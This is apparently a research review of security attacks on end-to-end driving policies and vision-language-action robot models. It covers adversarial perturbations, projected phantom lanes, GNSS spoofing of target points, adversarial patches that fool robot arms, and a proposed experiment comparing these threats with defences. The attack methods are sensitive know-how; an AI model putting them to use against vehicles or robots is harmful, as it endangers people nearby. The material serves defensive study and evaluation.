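*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) tested adversarial perturbations and projected phantoms on the same policy. The test vehicle was a small robot with one camera, moving at 1 to 2 metres a second. A neural network took the lower half of each image and predicted a point on the road to steer towards. Each attack had ten trials, each with 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds under attack.

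The digital attacks altered the images inside the vehicle's software, while the phantom attack used a projector to display false lane lines on the ground. The study measured how far the steering command departed from its normal average and how much the attack slowed the computer.

| Condition | Change in steering | Increase in processing time |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.018 | None |
| Goodfellow's single-step attack | 0.272 | 24% |
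| Projected gradient descent (PGD) | 0.419 | 3,360% |
| Projected lane lines | 0.274 | −6.5% |

The single-step attack and the projected lanes changed the steering by almost the same amount, but for different reasons. The single-step attack made the network misread an image of the real track, whereas with the projector, Nguyen and colleagues say, the model "operates correctly on its input". Better training could help the network ignore the altered pixels, but rejecting the projected lanes would require evidence that they are only light, or another source of information about the track.

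The experiment doesn't show which threat is stronger. The digital changes were limited to 1 in the network's normalised units, or about 57 of the 255 colour steps, which is seven times the common 8/255 limit. The PGD attack also used unusual settings. It started from random noise within the limit and took ten steps of 0.01, so the search could move each value by at most 0.1, a tenth of the limit. Most of the change may therefore have been random noise.

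PGD also ran on the vehicle's own computer and reduced the frame rate by 68.5%. This delay may have caused some of PGD's effect on steering. The researchers propose using such slowdowns as a "fingerprint" to identify an attack, but an attacker who computed the changes on another machine wouldn't slow the vehicle's computer. Without that clue, it would be difficult to distinguish the single-step attack from the projected lanes by looking at steering alone.

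Nguyen and colleagues tested no defences and didn't measure whether the vehicle left its lane or hit anything. They say their results may not apply to larger vehicles with several sensors.

### A target point in the wrong place

Some driving policies receive their directions as a target point, the next position on the planned route relative to the car. The car calculates this point by comparing the route with its estimated position, which may depend on GNSS. A false position can therefore change the policy's instructions without altering any camera or lidar reading.

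Let G be the next point on the route, p the car's true position, and R the rotation that converts map directions into directions relative to the car. The correct target point is g = R(G − p). If an attacker shifts the reported position by s, the policy receives

g′ = R(G − p − s) = g − Rs.

The target point therefore moves in the opposite direction to the false position. Suppose the target is 20 metres straight ahead and the attacker shifts the car's reported position 2 metres to the right. The target then appears 2 metres to the left, at an angle of about 6 degrees. At 5 metres, the angle would be about 22 degrees. A car that followed only the target would end up 2 metres to the left of its route.

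A policy also has camera and lidar readings that show the real lane, but training may not teach it what to do when the lane and the target point disagree, because they nearly always match in ordinary recordings. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) found that many leading policies depend strongly on following the target point to recover after drifting off course. This normally makes them safer, but it could also give an attacker who spoofs GNSS more influence over their steering.

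FusionRipper exploited periods when GNSS dominated a modular vehicle's position estimate. An end-to-end policy might resist such an attack better if it relies on the lane markings, or worse if it relies on the target. Sahu and colleagues didn't alter the position data in their tests, and Zhang and colleagues considered GNSS attacks only on modular systems, so neither study settles the question. A simple simulation could shift the target by 0.5, 1 and 2 metres and measure how far the car moves within its lane. To represent a real attack, the shifts would also have to get past the vehicle's localization software.

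### Robots that know where their own arms are

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) apply the same approach to robots, turning images and a written instruction directly into movements. *Phantom Menace* (2025) describes six attacks on VLAs' cameras and two on their microphones, and reports that the damage varied by task and model. The paper proposes adversarial training as a defence, which could help against distorted inputs but not against plausible false ones.

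Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, use proprioception, a robot arm's measurements of its own position from sensors in its joints. An adversarial patch in the camera's view can't change those measurements.

The researchers noticed that patches which work across many tasks tend to disturb how the model perceives the robot. Some patches suppress the visual features of the real arm, while others create arm-like features at the patch's location, as if a second robot were there. In simulation, the researchers optimised seven patches on one group of tasks and tested them on four groups. With a patch in view, the public model OpenVLA completed no more than 10% of the tasks in any group.

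Their defence works as follows:

1. It uses the joint measurements and the known shape of the arm to calculate where the arm should appear in the camera image.
2. It compares the model's visual features in each part of the image with typical features of the robot and of the background. This gives each part k a weight πₖ, which is high if it looks like the robot to the model.
3. It measures how far these robot-like areas are from the place where the arm should be.
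4. If the distance is too large, it raises an alarm and hides the most suspicious areas from the model's image encoder.

The distance is

D = √(Σ πₖdₖ²),

where dₖ is the distance from part k to the nearest part of the expected arm. If all the weight falls on the real arm, D is zero. If half of it falls on a false arm 80 pixels away, D is √(0.5 × 80²), or about 57 pixels.

Wang, Li and Xu also tested two adaptive attacks. One was designed to leave the robot's visual features intact, and the other to keep the distance D small. Both disrupted the robot less effectively, which suggests that the patches depended on the effect the defence measures. An attacker could still look for a patch that changes how the model perceives an object instead of the arm.

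Unlike the computed patches, the phantom-robot attack adds another robot arm to the scene. The model can correctly identify a second arm in the image, but the image doesn't show which arm the robot controls. The joint sensors provide that information.

The robot can't use this check on a phantom pedestrian because it has no sensor inside a pedestrian. Even for arms, the check shows only where the robot's own arm is. A real second arm of the same type might set off the same alarm, and hiding that arm from the model could cause a collision. The method also works only if the attacker can't change the joint measurements.

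Cars can use the same idea in a limited way. A car's cameras usually capture little of the car itself, but the car can measure its speed from its wheels and compare that with the movement in the images. This could expose a false video that shows the wrong motion, but not a phantom pedestrian placed correctly in an otherwise genuine view.

### An experiment to compare the two threats

A fair comparison of sensor spoofing and adversarial examples would test both against one policy in closed loop, with the same streets, traffic and intended harmful outcome. A policy like Transfuser would be suitable because it uses both cameras and lidar. Each scene would test whether an attacker can make the car stop in an empty lane and whether they can make it drive into a pedestrian.

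A simulator can produce a perfectly coherent spoof. Researchers would create a phantom by adding a pedestrian that every simulated sensor records but the car can drive through. They would hide a pedestrian by adding one that the car can hit but no sensor records. The false readings would update correctly as the car moved. This gives the attacker more control than any published spoofing equipment does, so the test would measure the worst case.

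For the adversarial example, researchers would optimise a computed pattern over many distances and angles and put it on a roadside board or the pedestrian's clothes. They would also need a random pattern of the same size, to find out whether the policy reacts to the computed pattern or to any unfamiliar object. The table shows the results expected from the earlier arguments for the tests in which the attacker tries to stop the car. "Lidar authentication" is an idealised defence that removes every counterfeit lidar point.

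| Condition | What the readings show | Expected effect of robust training | Expected effect of lidar authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pedestrian | The real street | The car should still brake | The car should still brake |
| Computed pattern on a board | The real street | Fewer unnecessary stops | None |
| Phantom in lidar only | A conflict between camera and lidar | Uncertain | The phantom disappears |
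| Phantom in camera and lidar | A consistent false street | None, unless the car also brakes less for real pedestrians | The phantom remains in the camera |
| Shifted GNSS position | The real street, with a false target point | Little or none | None |

The test with a perfect phantom in both sensors mainly checks the experiment itself. If training made the policy ignore the phantom but still brake for a real pedestrian, the false readings must have contained some trace of the spoofing. Tests that add the flaws of real equipment, such as the way injected lidar points shift between frames, would be more useful. Increasing these flaws step by step would show how accurate a spoof must be to evade a given defence.

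The attacker should know about each defence and have the same number of attempts to get around each one. Otherwise, one threat could look weaker only because the researchers put less effort into it. Each condition also needs about 90 runs to reliably distinguish a 50% failure rate from a 30% one.

Researchers should report collisions, unnecessary stops, hard braking and lane departures separately, because one driving score can hide the difference between a car that crashes and one that won't move. Running the same attacks on a modular system with the same sensors would show how much of the result comes from the end-to-end design. For example, if a brief lidar phantom made the end-to-end policy brake but not the modular system, researchers could add a tracker to the policy and test whether it still braked.
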